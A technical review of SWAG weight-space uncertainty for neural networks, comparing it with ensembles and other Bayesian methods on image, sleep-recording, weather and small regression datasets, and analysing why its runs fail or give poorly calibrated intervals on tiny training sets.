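The second setting at prediction time is the factor in front of the covariance, which is 0.5 in the published formula. On the CIFAR-100 WideResNet, 0.25 and 0.5 worked best, and 0.5 did better over several repetitions. A larger factor widens the Gaussian, which makes the averaged prediction less confident and so reduces the penalty for mistakes, but it also moves each sampled network farther from the good solution and makes it predict worse.

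That balance depends on the learning rate in the collection phase. In the one-weight model, the variance of the snapshots is roughly proportional to the learning rate, so halving the factor has about the same effect on the width as halving the rate. Changing the factor takes far less compute than changing the rate, because it requires only new draws and not a new collection phase.

Jordahn and colleagues tried 21 learning rates for each trained network and collected snapshots for 100 epochs at each rate. For their smaller WideResNet, this took 2,100 epochs per network, while training the network itself took at most 100. The same computing time would have been enough to train 20 more networks.

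### One region of good solutions or several

SWAG's snapshots all come from one training run with small steps, so they stay within one region of low loss, often called a basin. A network trained from a different random start usually ends up in another basin, with different weights and somewhat different mistakes. A Gaussian fitted in the first basin assigns almost no probability to the second, whatever the values of T, K and the scale.

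A deep ensemble covers several basins by averaging the predictions of independently trained networks, but it keeps only one point in each. MultiSWAG, which Wilson and Izmailov proposed in 2020, fits a SWAG Gaussian in each basin and mixes them with equal weight. With M networks, its distribution over weights is

q(θ) = (1/M) Σₘ N(θₘ, Σₘ)

where θₘ and Σₘ are the mean and covariance from network m. The variance of a prediction is then the average variance within the basins plus the variance between their means. Suppose three networks give a class average probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and the draws around each network have a standard deviation of 0.1. The variance between networks is 0.087 and the variance within them 0.01, so a plain ensemble of the three already captures about 90 per cent of the total. When the networks agree, the within-basin part is all that remains.

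Maddox and colleagues tested PreResNet-164 on CIFAR-100. One SWAG model, from a single training run, had an NLL of 0.660, which was better than an ensemble of three SGD networks (0.692) but worse than an ensemble of five (0.648). An ensemble of three SWAG models had the lowest NLL, 0.618. The single SWAG model was less accurate than the three-network SGD ensemble, classifying 79.9 per cent of the images correctly compared with 82.1 per cent.

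The experiment did not include an ensemble of three SWA networks as a control, so it cannot show how much of the 0.618 is due to the covariances. Jordahn and colleagues included that control. They trained 30 networks for each of five combinations of dataset and architecture, covering images, movie-review sentiment and molecular energies, and built ensembles of up to 20. The table gives their results for the smaller WideResNet on CIFAR-100.

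| Networks in the ensemble | NLL, ordinary | NLL, SWA | NLL, SWAG | ECE, ordinary | ECE, SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.022 | 1.002 | 0.960 | 0.066 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.885 | 0.876 | 0.863 | 0.019 | 0.037 |
| 5 | 0.799 | 0.796 | 0.802 | 0.034 | 0.063 |
| 20 | 0.755 | 0.754 | 0.772 | 0.049 | 0.079 |

When training data are plentiful, SWAG is clearly the best choice for a single network. Its advantage is gone at five networks, and at 20 its covariances make the results worse. Across all the datasets, SWAG ranked first by likelihood for one, two and five networks, and the ordinary ensemble ranked first for ten and 20.

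The two ECE columns suggest that the ensemble is underconfident because its members were already well calibrated. Jordahn and colleagues chose each network's collection learning rate by its own validation likelihood, so each SWAG model was well calibrated by itself, and averaging such models raises accuracy more than confidence. Going from one SWAG model to 20 raised accuracy from 74.4 to 79.4 per cent but quadrupled the calibration error. Underconfidence would also explain why shrinking the covariances improved most of the large ensembles. Tuning the width for the whole ensemble might remove the problem, but Jordahn and colleagues left that to future work.

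These results disagree with the 2019 results on how many ordinary networks it takes to match one SWAG model. In the table, two ordinary networks beat one SWAG model. On CIFAR-10 with the larger WideResNet, SWAG (0.146) fell between two networks (0.161) and five (0.134), which is closer to the 2019 finding.

The quality of the ordinary networks probably accounts for much of the difference. Jordahn and colleagues lowered the learning rate smoothly towards zero and stopped training when the validation likelihood was best. Switching to the SWA mean then improved the CIFAR-100 NLL by only 0.020. In the 2019 CIFAR-100 experiments, the same change improved it by 0.13 to 0.45, which suggests that the SGD networks there were weaker baselines. The architectures also differed, and so did the normalization layers, because Jordahn and colleagues avoided batch normalization, which requires an extra pass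 over the training data for each draw.

The ordinary ensemble also needs less storage. With K = 100, each SWAG model takes up as much space as 102 networks, so 20 SWAG models take up as much as about 2,000 networks.

Other Bayesian methods also have trouble beating ensembles. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* proposes writing each weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices and learning a distribution over those, which takes up to 33 times fewer parameters than an ensemble of five networks. The method recognized unfamiliar inputs much better than standard variational inference, but the ensembles could still achieve better likelihood when the test data resembled the training data.

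### When the test data come from somewhere else

The STL-10 result suggests that SWAG is most useful when conditions change after training. Sørensen, Richter and colleagues tested this with real changes in conditions in an October 2026 comparison, *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*. They trained two networks to label four-second windows of rodent brain and muscle recordings as wakefulness, REM sleep or non-REM sleep. The training set held about 3.5 million labelled windows from healthy mice. The shifted test sets came from narcoleptic mice, from other laboratories and from rats.

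SWAG used T = 200 snapshots collected over a little under six epochs, K = 100 deviations and S = 30 draws. The ensembles had ten members, and MultiSWAG made 30 draws from each member. The table gives each network's NLL on held-out recordings of the original kind and its average NLL over the five shifted datasets, for the convolutional network U-Sleep and the recurrent network CNN-GRU.

| Method | U-Sleep, same kind | U-Sleep, shifted | CNN-GRU, same kind | CNN-GRU, shifted |
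|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 0.186 | 0.481 | 0.161 | 0.423 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.186 | 0.481 | 0.161 | 0.423 |
| SWA | 0.141 | 0.435 | 0.135 | 0.396 |
| SWAG | 0.138 | 0.376 | 0.137 | 0.361 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.142 | 0.299 | 0.141 | 0.347 |
| MultiSWA (ensemble of SWA networks) | 0.133 | 0.315 | 0.133 | 0.382 |
| MultiSWAG | 0.133 | 0.311 | 0.136 | 0.352 |

When the test data resemble the training data, using SWAG's covariance as well as its mean barely improves the results, and it slightly worsens them for CNN-GRU. On shifted data, the covariance helps in all four comparisons of SWAG with SWA and of MultiSWAG with MultiSWA, but the deep ensemble still has the best NLL for both networks.

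MultiSWAG came first only when Sørensen and colleagues ranked the methods within each dataset and averaged the ranks. Its average rank was 4.4, against 6.7 for the deep ensemble. Average rank and average NLL can favor different methods because a few datasets with very large losses dominate the average NLL, while every dataset counts equally in the average rank. The comparison is also quite uncertain because the single-network results come from five training runs each and the ensembles share members drawn from a pool of 20.

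Jordahn and colleagues found a similar pattern in a different test, which measured how well a model's uncertainty separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Ensembles with a Gaussian around each network did slightly better at this than ordinary ensembles, even with 20 members, but predicted familiar data less well.

The two studies disagree about ordinary ensembles on familiar data. In the sleep study, a deep ensemble of ten networks did worse than a single SWA network. The starting networks differ here too. Sørensen and colleagues trained theirs for a fixed time with no early stopping, reported a single learning rate and kept the final weights. Averaging 200 later snapshots lowered U-Sleep's NLL by 24 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for the CIFAR-100 network of Jordahn and colleagues. When the ordinary network has not converged, SWA provides some of the improvement that a falling learning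 rate would otherwise give.

The Laplace results also conflict. Last-layer Laplace, which puts a Gaussian on the final layer only, changed nothing in the sleep study but improved single networks in the tests of Jordahn and colleagues, for instance from 0.222 to 0.208 on CIFAR-10. Jordahn and colleagues tuned the width of the prior on validation data after training, while Sørensen and colleagues kept the prior from training. With 3.5 million labels, the posterior is so narrow that samples from it are nearly identical, whereas the spread of SWAG's samples does not shrink as the training set grows. SWAG's advantage under shift may therefore come from being wider than the local posterior, which would make it a useful hedge but not a better approximation of that posterior.

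SWAG's better probabilities helped with some decisions but not others. For U-Sleep, SWAG raised the score for recognizing shifted recordings from 0.72 to 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But its uncertainty was no better than the ordinary network's at finding the windows on which two human scorers disagreed (0.75 versus 0.76). Such disagreement reflects ambiguous signals more than unknown weights, so averaging over weights cannot be expected to reveal it.

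### A weather model whose draws hardly differ

SWAG did much worse in a test on weather forecasting. Yadav, Adebiyi and Zhang (2026), in *Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models with Inference-Time Stochastic Attention*, adapted ClimaX, a pretrained weather model with 108 million weights, to predict a standard measure of air pressure patterns three days ahead. They froze most of the original weights, trained small add-on matrices called LoRA adapters on decades of weather records, and fitted SWAG to the adapters alone.

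Calibration was measured by ranking each actual outcome among 19 draws from its forecast. If the forecasts are calibrated, all 20 possible ranks are equally likely. The score is the distance between the observed distribution of ranks and this uniform one, so 0 means perfect calibration. If the draws were identical and the outcomes fell above and below them equally often, the score would be 0.225. SWAG scored 0.2253, so its draws gave about as much information about the forecast error as a single forecast would.

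One explanation is that the covariance is too small. Yadav and colleagues tested this by multiplying SWAG's variance by factors from 1 to 64. Larger factors brought the coverage closer to the target but widened the intervals and eventually made the forecasts less accurate. Calibration was best at 64, but the distance was still 0.116, and the 90 per cent intervals contained 60.9 per cent of outcomes.

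Stretching the predictions themselves worked better. Yadav and colleagues multiplied each draw's deviation from the average of the 19 draws by a constant fitted to held-out data, and the distance fell to 0.068. On the summer forecasts, this widened the intervals 29-fold, from 35 to 1,020 units. If predictions changed linearly with the weights, the covariance would have to be multiplied by about 850 to widen the intervals as much. Such a large change to the weights would damage the network, whereas stretching the predictions leaves their average unchanged.

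Weight uncertainty also cannot account for all of the forecast error in this set-up. ClimaX returns a single forecast without a predicted variance, so the SWAG draws had to represent the whole error through differences in the adapter weights. With decades of training data those weights may be well determined, and most of the error would remain even if they were known exactly. The draws contain only epistemic uncertainty, and much of a three-day forecast error is likely to be aleatoric for this model. Classifiers avoid the problem because each network already outputs probabilities, and the molecular model of Jordahn and colleagues avoids it by predicting its own variance.

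MultiSWAG with ten separately trained models hardly helped. Its distance was 0.2244, and it took 11.9 days of computing, compared with 28.6 hours for one model. All ten models started from the same pretrained network, and training changed only a small part of it, so they probably stayed much closer together than ten networks trained from scratch would have.

Yadav and colleagues compared SWAG with their own method, which randomizes the network's attention weights at prediction time and scored 0.047 after three minutes of calibration. Their method has a width fitted to held-out forecast errors, so the fair comparison is with SWAG after stretching, which scored 0.068. That gap is much smaller than the one before stretching, though their method's intervals were still about a third narrower.

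### No direct test against Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

All these comparisons measure prediction quality. To test whether SWAG's Gaussian resembles the posterior, one would compare it with draws from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), the reference method for sampling from a posterior. HMC treats the weights as a particle and simulates its path over the loss surface, using gradients computed from all n examples. It then accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that makes the draws follow the posterior in the long run.

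Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) takes too much computation to be practical for large networks. Jordahn and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 experiment in which some HMC chains needed more than 60 million epochs, and note that later researchers doubted whether even those chains had explored the whole posterior. Jordahn, Maddox, Sørensen, Yadav and their colleagues did not run HMC alongside SWAG.

A good score under distribution shift is not a substitute for that test. Sørensen and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a more accurate posterior approximation is not always more robust when the inputs change. The black corner pixel discussed earlier is an example. A test image with a bright corner adds random noise to the prediction of every network drawn from the exact posterior, while SWAG would probably avoid this noise because its covariance is wrong for the weights attached to that pixel.

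## Failed runs and unreliable intervals on training sets of tens to hundreds of examples

On the weather data, the problem with SWAG was that its draws hardly differed. With a few dozen training examples, the training run can also break down, or it can finish but produce prediction intervals several times wider than the data justify.

### The 2019 regressions

Maddox and colleagues tested SWAG on six regression datasets from the public UCI repository, with 308 to 11,934 examples each. Their network had one hidden layer of 50 units and predicted both a mean and a noise variance. They trained it for 50 epochs, starting SWAG at epoch 25, with minibatches of a tenth of the dataset. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay by hand on one random seed, then ran 20 other seeds, each time training on a random 90 per cent of the data. SGD had trouble converging on the Concrete dataset, so they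 switched to Adam there, an optimizer that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients.

The table gives the coverage of 95 per cent intervals and the NLL for the plain SGD network and for SWAG. NLL can be negative here because a probability density can exceed 1.

| Dataset | Examples | Coverage, SGD | Coverage, SWAG | NLL, SGD | NLL, SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 308 | 0.895 | 0.898 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
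| Boston | 506 | 0.913 | 0.936 | 2.54 | 2.47 |
| Energy | 768 | 0.947 | 0.951 | 1.74 | 1.68 |
| Concrete | 1,030 | 0.909 | 0.930 | 3.02 | 3.05 |
| Power | 9,568 | 0.956 | 0.957 | 2.77 | 2.78 |
| Naval | 11,934 | 0.948 | 0.967 | −6.57 | −6.71 |

SWAG's coverage lies between 0.90 and 0.97, and on four datasets it is closer to 0.95 than the plain network's. But the plain network was already close, because it predicts the noise variance and so has intervals without weight uncertainty, and SWAG changed the coverage by at most 0.023. On Yacht, a test set holds about 31 examples, so one example shifts its coverage by three percentage points, ten times the difference between the two methods on that dataset. Maddox and colleagues give no interval widths for these datasets.

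SWAG also had few training steps to sample from. With nine or ten minibatches per epoch, the 25 collection epochs contain about 225 to 250 steps regardless of dataset size. In a weight direction where consecutive steps have a correlation of 0.99, that amounts to roughly one independent snapshot. These results therefore show that a small, hand-tuned network with a variance output can have good coverage and keep it when SWAG is added. The smallest training set had about 277 examples, so the results don't show whether this holds at n = 30.

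### Fifty new training sets at every size

Zhan and colleagues tested training sets this small in *Unstable Rankings*, using one synthetic dataset and four real ones: Energy (the energy needs of buildings), Concrete (compressive strength), Kin8nm (robot-arm kinematics) and Yacht (hull hydrodynamics). They kept a fixed 30 per cent of each dataset for testing. From the rest they drew 50 random training sets at each of up to five sizes, and they trained every method from scratch on each training set.

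All methods used the network with two layers of 64 units described earlier. For SWAG, Zhan and colleagues ran SGD with momentum 0.9 and a learning rate that started at 0.01 and fell towards zero along half a cosine wave (cosine annealing). They collected snapshots from epoch 300 onward and drew S = 50 weight vectors for each prediction. A run counted as failed if its loss became NaN ("not a number", the result of an overflow or an undefined operation) or if it collected fewer than two snapshots. The table gives the number of failed runs out of 50.

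| n | Synthetic | Energy | Concrete | Kin8nm | Yacht |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21 | 12 | 7 | 11 | 6 |
| 50 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 200 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 500 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | – |

On the synthetic data, only 58 per cent of runs were valid at n = 30, but all were valid at n = 200 and above. On Energy, 94 per cent were valid at n = 200, the largest size the dataset allowed. Fifty valid runs out of fifty do not rule out failure, since a true failure rate of 6 per cent would still produce that result about one time in 20.

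The same group tested more sizes in a companion paper, *A Tale of Two Variances* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which used six regression datasets and nine sizes from n = 10 to n = 2,000, again with 50 training sets each. They left SWAG out of the main analysis because at small n it often failed to collect enough snapshots. MC dropout, deep ensembles, the ordinary network and Bayes by Backprop, which learns a mean and a variance for every weight, gave valid output at every size. All of SWAG's runs were valid starting at n = 50 for Tetouan (a city's power use), 100 for Protein and the synthetic data, 200 for Kin8nm and 500 for Seoul Bike (bicycle rentals). On Make Regression, artificial data generated with scikit-learn, SWAG had failures at every size, including n = 2,000. They do not report how many runs failed at each size.

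### What the surviving runs were worth

The next table gives results for the synthetic data in *Unstable Rankings*. SWAG's figures are averages over valid runs only, with the standard deviation of CRPS across runs in brackets. Coverage and width are for 90 per cent intervals.

| n | CRPS, SWAG | CRPS, deep ensemble | CRPS, MC dropout | Coverage, SWAG | Width, SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.40 (1.61) | 0.223 | 0.240 | 0.92 | 7.98 |
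| 50 | 1.29 (2.55) | 0.206 | 0.192 | 0.89 | 5.83 |
| 100 | 0.42 (0.36) | 0.194 | 0.178 | 0.92 | 2.92 |
| 200 | 0.190 (0.046) | 0.186 | 0.161 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 500 | 0.175 (0.010) | 0.170 | 0.149 | 0.56 | 0.41 |

We can judge these numbers because we know how the synthetic data were generated. The eight inputs are independent standard normal variables with fixed coefficients, and the noise has standard deviation 0.3 + 0.5|x₁|, which averages 0.70. If the mean outcome is the weighted sum of the inputs, the outcomes have a standard deviation of 3.24, and a forecaster who knew the true distribution would have a CRPS of 0.39. MC dropout's 0.149 is far below that, so the scores must refer to rescaled outcomes, presumably with a standard deviation of 1. On that scale, the same forecaster would have a CRPS of 0.12 and 90 per cent intervals 0.71 wide on average. A forecaster who ignored the inputs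 and always predicted the overall distribution of outcomes would have a CRPS of 0.56 and intervals 3.29 wide.

At n = 30 and n = 50, SWAG did worse on average than a forecaster that ignores the inputs. Its intervals at n = 30 were more than twice as wide as that forecaster's, so their coverage of 0.92 is unimpressive. At n = 200, the average width was above the ideal 0.71 but coverage was only 0.80, which suggests that some intervals were much too wide and others much too narrow. At n = 500, the intervals were narrower than the noise alone requires, and would have missed about a third of the outcomes even if they had been perfectly centred and proportional to the noise.

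At n = 500, the deep ensemble had a coverage of 0.56 and a width of 0.44, nearly the same as SWAG. MC dropout did better, with a coverage of 0.84 at a width of 0.78.

SWAG's averages at small n may depend on a few very bad runs. At n = 50, the 44 valid runs had a mean of 1.29 and a standard deviation of 2.55. Forty-three runs at 0.90 and one at 17.9 would produce nearly the same figures, but so would many other mixtures. A median would help distinguish these possibilities, but Zhan and colleagues report only means and standard deviations.

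Excluding failed runs also makes the comparison uneven. At n = 30, SWAG's average covers only the 29 training sets on which it didn't fail, while the other methods' averages cover all 50. SWAG's mean CRPS on those 29 sets was 1.40, compared with 0.31 for the ordinary network over all 50 (lower is better). Using the ordinary network on the 21 sets where SWAG failed would have given an average of about 0.94 over all 50, better than SWAG's 1.40.

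### How much a single run can tell

Most users train once, on the only data they have. In *A Tale of Two Variances*, Zhan and colleagues measured how far a single run's CRPS typically is from the mean of the 50 runs, as a percentage of that mean. The ordinary network's error reached 40 per cent on Kin8nm at n = 500 and 94 per cent on Seoul Bike at n = 100. In the Seoul Bike case, only 6 per cent of single runs came within 10 per cent of the mean. MC dropout's error stayed below 10 per cent on Kin8nm and below 20 per cent on Seoul Bike.

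This measure was not computed for SWAG, but it is essentially the standard deviation divided by the mean, and the synthetic results in *Unstable Rankings* include both. The ratio is 115 per cent at n = 30, 198 per cent at n = 50, 85 per cent at n = 100, 24 per cent at n = 200 and 6 per cent at n = 500. With up to about 100 examples, one SWAG run is therefore a very poor guide to the next.

*Unstable Rankings* also gives a formula for the probability that a new experiment would rank two methods in the same order as their mean scores. The formula divides the difference in means by the combined spread of the two methods and converts the result to a probability using a Gaussian distribution. At n = 30, the deep ensemble has only about a 76 per cent chance of beating SWAG, although SWAG's mean CRPS is six times as high. This figure is rough because the formula uses a Gaussian and SWAG's scores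 are clearly skewed. At n = 200, the chance is 53 per cent.

### Where SWAG was competitive

The ranking changes on the real datasets.

| Dataset | n | CRPS, SWAG | CRPS, deep ensemble | CRPS, MC dropout | Coverage, SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 30 | 1.26 | 0.212 | 0.159 | 0.91 |
| Energy | 200 | 0.351 | 0.090 | 0.095 | 0.92 |
| Yacht | 30 | 1.70 | 0.254 | 0.267 | 0.86 |
| Yacht | 100 | 0.804 | 0.122 | 0.179 | 0.94 |
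| Concrete | 30 | 0.772 | 0.477 | 0.454 | 0.90 |
| Concrete | 100 | 0.401 | 0.423 | 0.409 | 0.73 |
| Concrete | 500 | 0.413 | 0.416 | 0.405 | 0.51 |
| Kin8nm | 30 | 1.55 | 0.608 | 0.580 | 0.86 |
| Kin8nm | 200 | 0.374 | 0.469 | 0.334 | 0.71 |
| Kin8nm | 500 | 0.277 | 0.537 | 0.251 | 0.74 |

On Energy and Yacht, SWAG had good coverage but scored four to eight times worse than the best alternative at every size in the table. On Concrete it was level with the other two methods from about n = 50, although Bayes by Backprop did better at n = 500, with a CRPS of 0.366. On Kin8nm it beat the deep ensemble at n = 200 and n = 500, partly because the ensemble's CRPS rose from 0.466 at n = 100 to 0.537 at n = 500.

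*A Tale of Two Variances* offers a reason for the ensemble's trouble. The training loss for a predicted mean μ and variance σ² is

½ log σ² + (y − μ)²/(2σ²)

and its gradient with respect to μ is −(y − μ)/σ². If the network predicts a large variance where its mean is wrong, the gradient that should correct the mean shrinks, and the error persists. Zhan and colleagues replaced the loss with β-NLL, a version that weakens this dependence on the variance. The erratic behaviour of the ordinary network on Kin8nm disappeared, whereas ten restarts or 2,000 epochs of training cured it only partly.

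In *Unstable Rankings*, SWAG's coverage on Concrete fell from 0.90 to 0.51 as n rose from 30 to 500. On the same dataset, with about 927 training examples, Maddox and colleagues found in 2019 that SWAG's 95 per cent intervals covered 0.93 of the outcomes. The plain networks' coverage differed even more, at 0.91 in 2019 and 0.11 in *Unstable Rankings* at n = 500. The 2019 network had 552 weights and trained for 50 epochs, while the later one had 4,866 weights and trained for 500 epochs. The larger network probably trained long enough to fit the noise in its training examples, and then predicted almost no noise for new ones. If so, much of SWAG's low coverage at n = 500 comes from the predicted noise variance and would remain even with a perfect covariance over the weights. The deep ensemble's results support this, because it has no SWAG covariance but had nearly the same coverage and interval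 width as SWAG on the synthetic data.

### Why runs break down

Zhan and colleagues argue that SWAG fails when there are few training examples because the gradient is weak and noisy. The weights then wander during SGD instead of settling near a minimum, and the fitted Gaussian becomes too wide. They did not test this explanation by varying only the gradient noise.

The reported settings do not include the minibatch size. If it was 30 or more, every step at n = 30 used the full training set, so the gradient had no minibatch noise. The training set's size cannot directly explain a shortage of snapshots, because collection starts at epoch 300 whatever n is. A run that saves one snapshot per epoch and finishes has as many at n = 30 as at n = 500. Changing n changes the number of steps between snapshots, which affects how useful they are but not how many there are. A run with fewer than two snapshots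 must have stopped early, most likely because it had diverged.

The optimizer is a plausible cause. Zhan and colleagues describe training the other methods that *A Tale of Two Variances* found valid everywhere with Adam or, for Bayes by Backprop, a separate variational procedure. Only SWAG used plain SGD with momentum. In the loss above, the curvature with respect to the predicted mean is 1/σ². For the single constant that the network adds to its predicted mean, the curvature h is therefore the average of 1/σ² over the training examples. SGD with momentum 0.9 diverges when the learning rate exceeds 3.8/h, so at a learning rate of 0.01 it diverges once the predicted variance falls below about 0.0026. Zhan and colleagues allowed predicted variances down to 0.001 during training, so the network could reach the unstable range. The other weights that feed the output further lower the learning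 rate at which SGD diverges.

A network with 4,866 weights and 30 examples can easily reach that range, because it can fit every example almost exactly and then shrink its predicted variance. The ordinary network did this when trained with Adam, and its 90 per cent intervals on the synthetic data had an average width of 0.000, to three decimals, at every training-set size up to n = 200. Adam tolerates the resulting huge gradients because it rescales its steps, but SGD multiplies them by the learning rate and may overflow. The learning rate is highest at the start of a cosine schedule, so an overflow would probably happen before epoch 300 and leave the run with no snapshots.

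Make Regression fits this account better than the wandering one. Its signal is nearly linear and its noise is low, so its gradients should be the easiest to follow, yet SWAG never became fully reliable on it. At n = 2,000 the deep ensemble had a CRPS of 0.04. A calibrated Gaussian forecast with that score has a standard deviation of about 0.07 and a variance of 0.005. At that variance, the learning rate limit for the constant alone is 0.019. If the last hidden layer's outputs have a squared length of just 1, the limit drops to about 0.0095. A learning rate of 0.01 would then be unstable even for a network that had learned the noise correctly. *A Tale of Two Variances* does not list SWAG's optimizer settings, so this calculation assumes they matched those in *Unstable Rankings*.

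Other evidence for the variance account is mixed. At n = 100, Energy and Yacht, the datasets with the lowest achievable CRPS, had the most failures, as the account predicts, but at n = 30 the synthetic data had the most. At most training-set sizes, the datasets differ by a few failed runs out of 50.

The companion paper is also inconsistent about whether SWAG had a variance output. Its main text groups SWAG with methods that have no dedicated variance output, but its appendix describes a shared network that returns a mean and a log variance for all methods. An experiment could test whether the failures disappear when SWAG's network is trained with β-NLL, or with Adam until epoch 300. If they do, a user with 50 examples has a simple remedy.

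### An entry that appears twice

*Unstable Rankings* probably contains an error in its NLL results. On the synthetic data, it reports the same NLL for SWAG at n = 30 and n = 500, 2.18 with a standard deviation of 1.14. Zhan and colleagues attribute the rise at n = 500 to over-dispersion, meaning that SWAG's distribution is too wide. But SWAG's intervals were narrowest at n = 500, and they missed 44 per cent of outcomes instead of the intended 10.

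The coverage and width allow a rough check. Suppose that all forecasts at a given n are Gaussian with the same standard deviation σ, and that the errors are Gaussian with standard deviation s. A 90 per cent interval is 3.29σ wide, which gives σ, and the coverage gives the ratio s/σ. The expected NLL is then

½ log 2π + log σ + s²/(2σ²)

| n | σ from the width | Estimated NLL | Reported NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
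| 30 | 2.42 | 2.26 | 2.18 |
| 50 | 1.77 | 2.01 | 1.84 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 1.24 | 1.04 |
| 200 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| 500 | 0.12 | 1.15 | 2.18 |

The estimates are within 0.2 of the reported values at the first four sizes but differ by 1.0 at the last. The last reported value could have been copied by mistake from the n = 30 column, or a few very overconfident predictions could have raised the true NLL well above the estimate. Either way, the estimate rises between n = 200 and n = 500, so the deterioration is probably real, and its cause is overconfidence.

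### Wide intervals where theory predicts narrow ones

SWAG's intervals on the synthetic data grew by a factor of 19 when n fell from 500 to 30, the opposite of what the one-weight model predicts. In that model, the posterior's standard deviation grows by a factor of 4.1 over the same range while SGD's scatter at a fixed learning rate stays the same, so SWAG's Gaussian should be too narrow at n = 30.

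Annealing makes this more surprising, because the learning rate shrinks instead of staying constant, as it usually does in SWAG. If the SWAG runs lasted 500 epochs, like the ordinary network's, the rate had dropped to 0.0035 by epoch 300, averaged 0.0012 while snapshots were collected, and ended near zero. The weights could then move about an eighth as far as at a constant rate of 0.01. The rate was below 0.00004 over the last 20 epochs, so the last 20 snapshots would be almost identical. If SWAG kept only those snapshots' deviations from the running mean, its low-rank part would describe little more than one direction.

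So the width must come from something the model leaves out. The model assumes that the weights have settled near a minimum, but a run can pass the failure rule while its loss is still high and its weights are still moving. SWAG would count that movement as variance. The intervals could also be wide because the network predicts the logarithm of the variance, which means that modest scatter in the weights can greatly increase the predicted variance. If a prediction's log variance has a standard deviation of 2 across weight draws, the average predicted variance is e², or 7.4, times its typical value. With a standard deviation of 3, it is 90 times. Zhan and colleagues do not report how much of the width came from disagreement between the predicted means and how much from the predicted variances, which would show whether scatter in the log variance widened the intervals.

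A wide interval alone doesn't prove that the posterior approximation is poor. Zhan and colleagues gave the ordinary network a weight decay of 0.00001. With 30 examples, that corresponds to a prior standard deviation of about 58 for every weight, which barely restricts the weights, so the exact posterior could also be very wide. CRPS measures how useful the forecasts are, and with 30 examples and a vague prior, even exact Bayesian inference may not produce useful forecasts.

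No fixed covariance multiplier would correct both intervals that are too narrow and intervals that are too wide. In the ClimaX weather experiment, Yadav and colleagues had to increase SWAG's variance. Multiplying it by 16 gave the best compromise between accuracy and interval width, but the 90 per cent intervals still covered only 32 per cent of outcomes. On the synthetic data at n = 30, the multiplier would have to be far below 1. Tuning it requires held-out examples, and setting aside ten of 30 removes a third of the training data.

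### Small datasets elsewhere

The smallest training sets tested by other groups are about as large as the largest tested by Zhan and colleagues. In *MUBen*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2023) compared uncertainty methods on predictions of molecular properties. Their smallest regression datasets, FreeSolv and ESOL, have 642 and 1,128 compounds, and they used 80 per cent of each for training. They split the data by molecular scaffold, so that the test compounds have different core structures from the training compounds, and averaged three runs per setting. Three of their four main networks were pretrained on unlabelled molecules, and the fourth was a plain network that took 200 computed chemical features as input.

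They ranked every combination of network and method on each of six regression datasets, then averaged the ranks. Adding SWAG worsened the average rank of all four networks, for both NLL and calibration error. The averages include datasets of up to 133,885 molecules, so they do not show how SWAG performs on small datasets alone. The table gives the NLL on Lipophilicity, which has about 3,360 training compounds.

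| Network | Weights (millions) | Plain network | SWAG | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network on chemical features | 0.16 | 0.615 | 0.719 | 0.617 |
| ChemBERTa | 3.4 | 1.237 | 1.581 | 0.976 |
| GROVER | 48.7 | 2.151 | 2.398 | 1.605 |
| Uni-Mol | 47.6 | 0.898 | 1.010 | 0.645 |

SWAG hardly changed the accuracy of the predicted values, so the worse NLL must come mainly from the predicted uncertainty. Li and colleagues suggest that the extra training steps needed to fit SWAG's distribution intensify overfitting. They stopped training by validation score for most methods, and SWAG's snapshot collection continues past that point. Their explanation is consistent with SWAG's overconfidence at n = 500 in *Unstable Rankings*, but it does not account for the very wide intervals at n = 30, a size they did not test. One exception was QM9, their largest dataset, where SWAG improved Uni-Mol's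 NLL from 0.01 to −0.46.

*Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* reports very wide SWAG intervals in forecasts of air pollution in Beijing. The recurrent network trained first with Adam, then with 25 epochs of SGD to collect the snapshots. SWAG's point forecasts were competitive and its coverage was much higher than that of the low-rank method the paper proposes, but its intervals averaged 87.0 in width. The other methods' forecasts missed by 10.5 to 10.8 on average. If SWAG's errors were about as large and Gaussian, 95 per cent intervals would need a width of only about 52. The paper also reports a SWAG run on hospital records, with 40,406 training cases and a network that predicts the probability of death. All five seeds finished with finite results under SGD. This may be because a classifier has no variance output that could collapse, or because the training set was over a thousand times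 larger than 30 cases, so the run doesn't show which explanation for the failures is right.

Medical imaging provides evidence only on SWAG's mean. *Deep Ensembles Are Robust to Occasional Catastrophic Failures of Individual DNNs* (2023) continued training 16 networks that outline the pancreas in CT scans, running SGD for 30 more epochs and averaging the weights saved after each one. The validation scores usually levelled off after 15 to 20 snapshots. With that many snapshots, the estimated variance of a single weight would still have a relative error of about a third, even if the snapshots were independent.

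As of early December 2026, no other group appears to have published a reply to either paper by Zhan and colleagues or repeated their SWAG runs. The evidence on SWAG below 100 training examples therefore comes from one group, one network architecture and one SGD recipe, whose minibatch size is unknown.

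## Snapshot collection when a pretrained model is fine-tuned on little data

Zhan and colleagues trained a network from random weights on a hundred examples, but people with that little data usually fine-tune, which means taking a model that someone else has trained on a large dataset and adjusting it to their own task. Because the starting weights are already good, fine-tuning often lasts only a few epochs, so saving one snapshot per epoch yields only a handful.

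### Fewer weights to describe

The usual way to fine-tune a large language model is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It freezes each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and learns an update that is the product of two thin matrices, called an adapter:

W = W₀ + AB

If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096, then A is 4,096 by r and B is r by 4,096, where r is the adapter rank. With r = 8, fine-tuning trains 65,536 weights instead of 16.8 million. Meta's LLaMA-2-7B has 7 billion weights, but adapting two matrices in each of its 32 layers, plus the output layer, requires training about 4.5 million.

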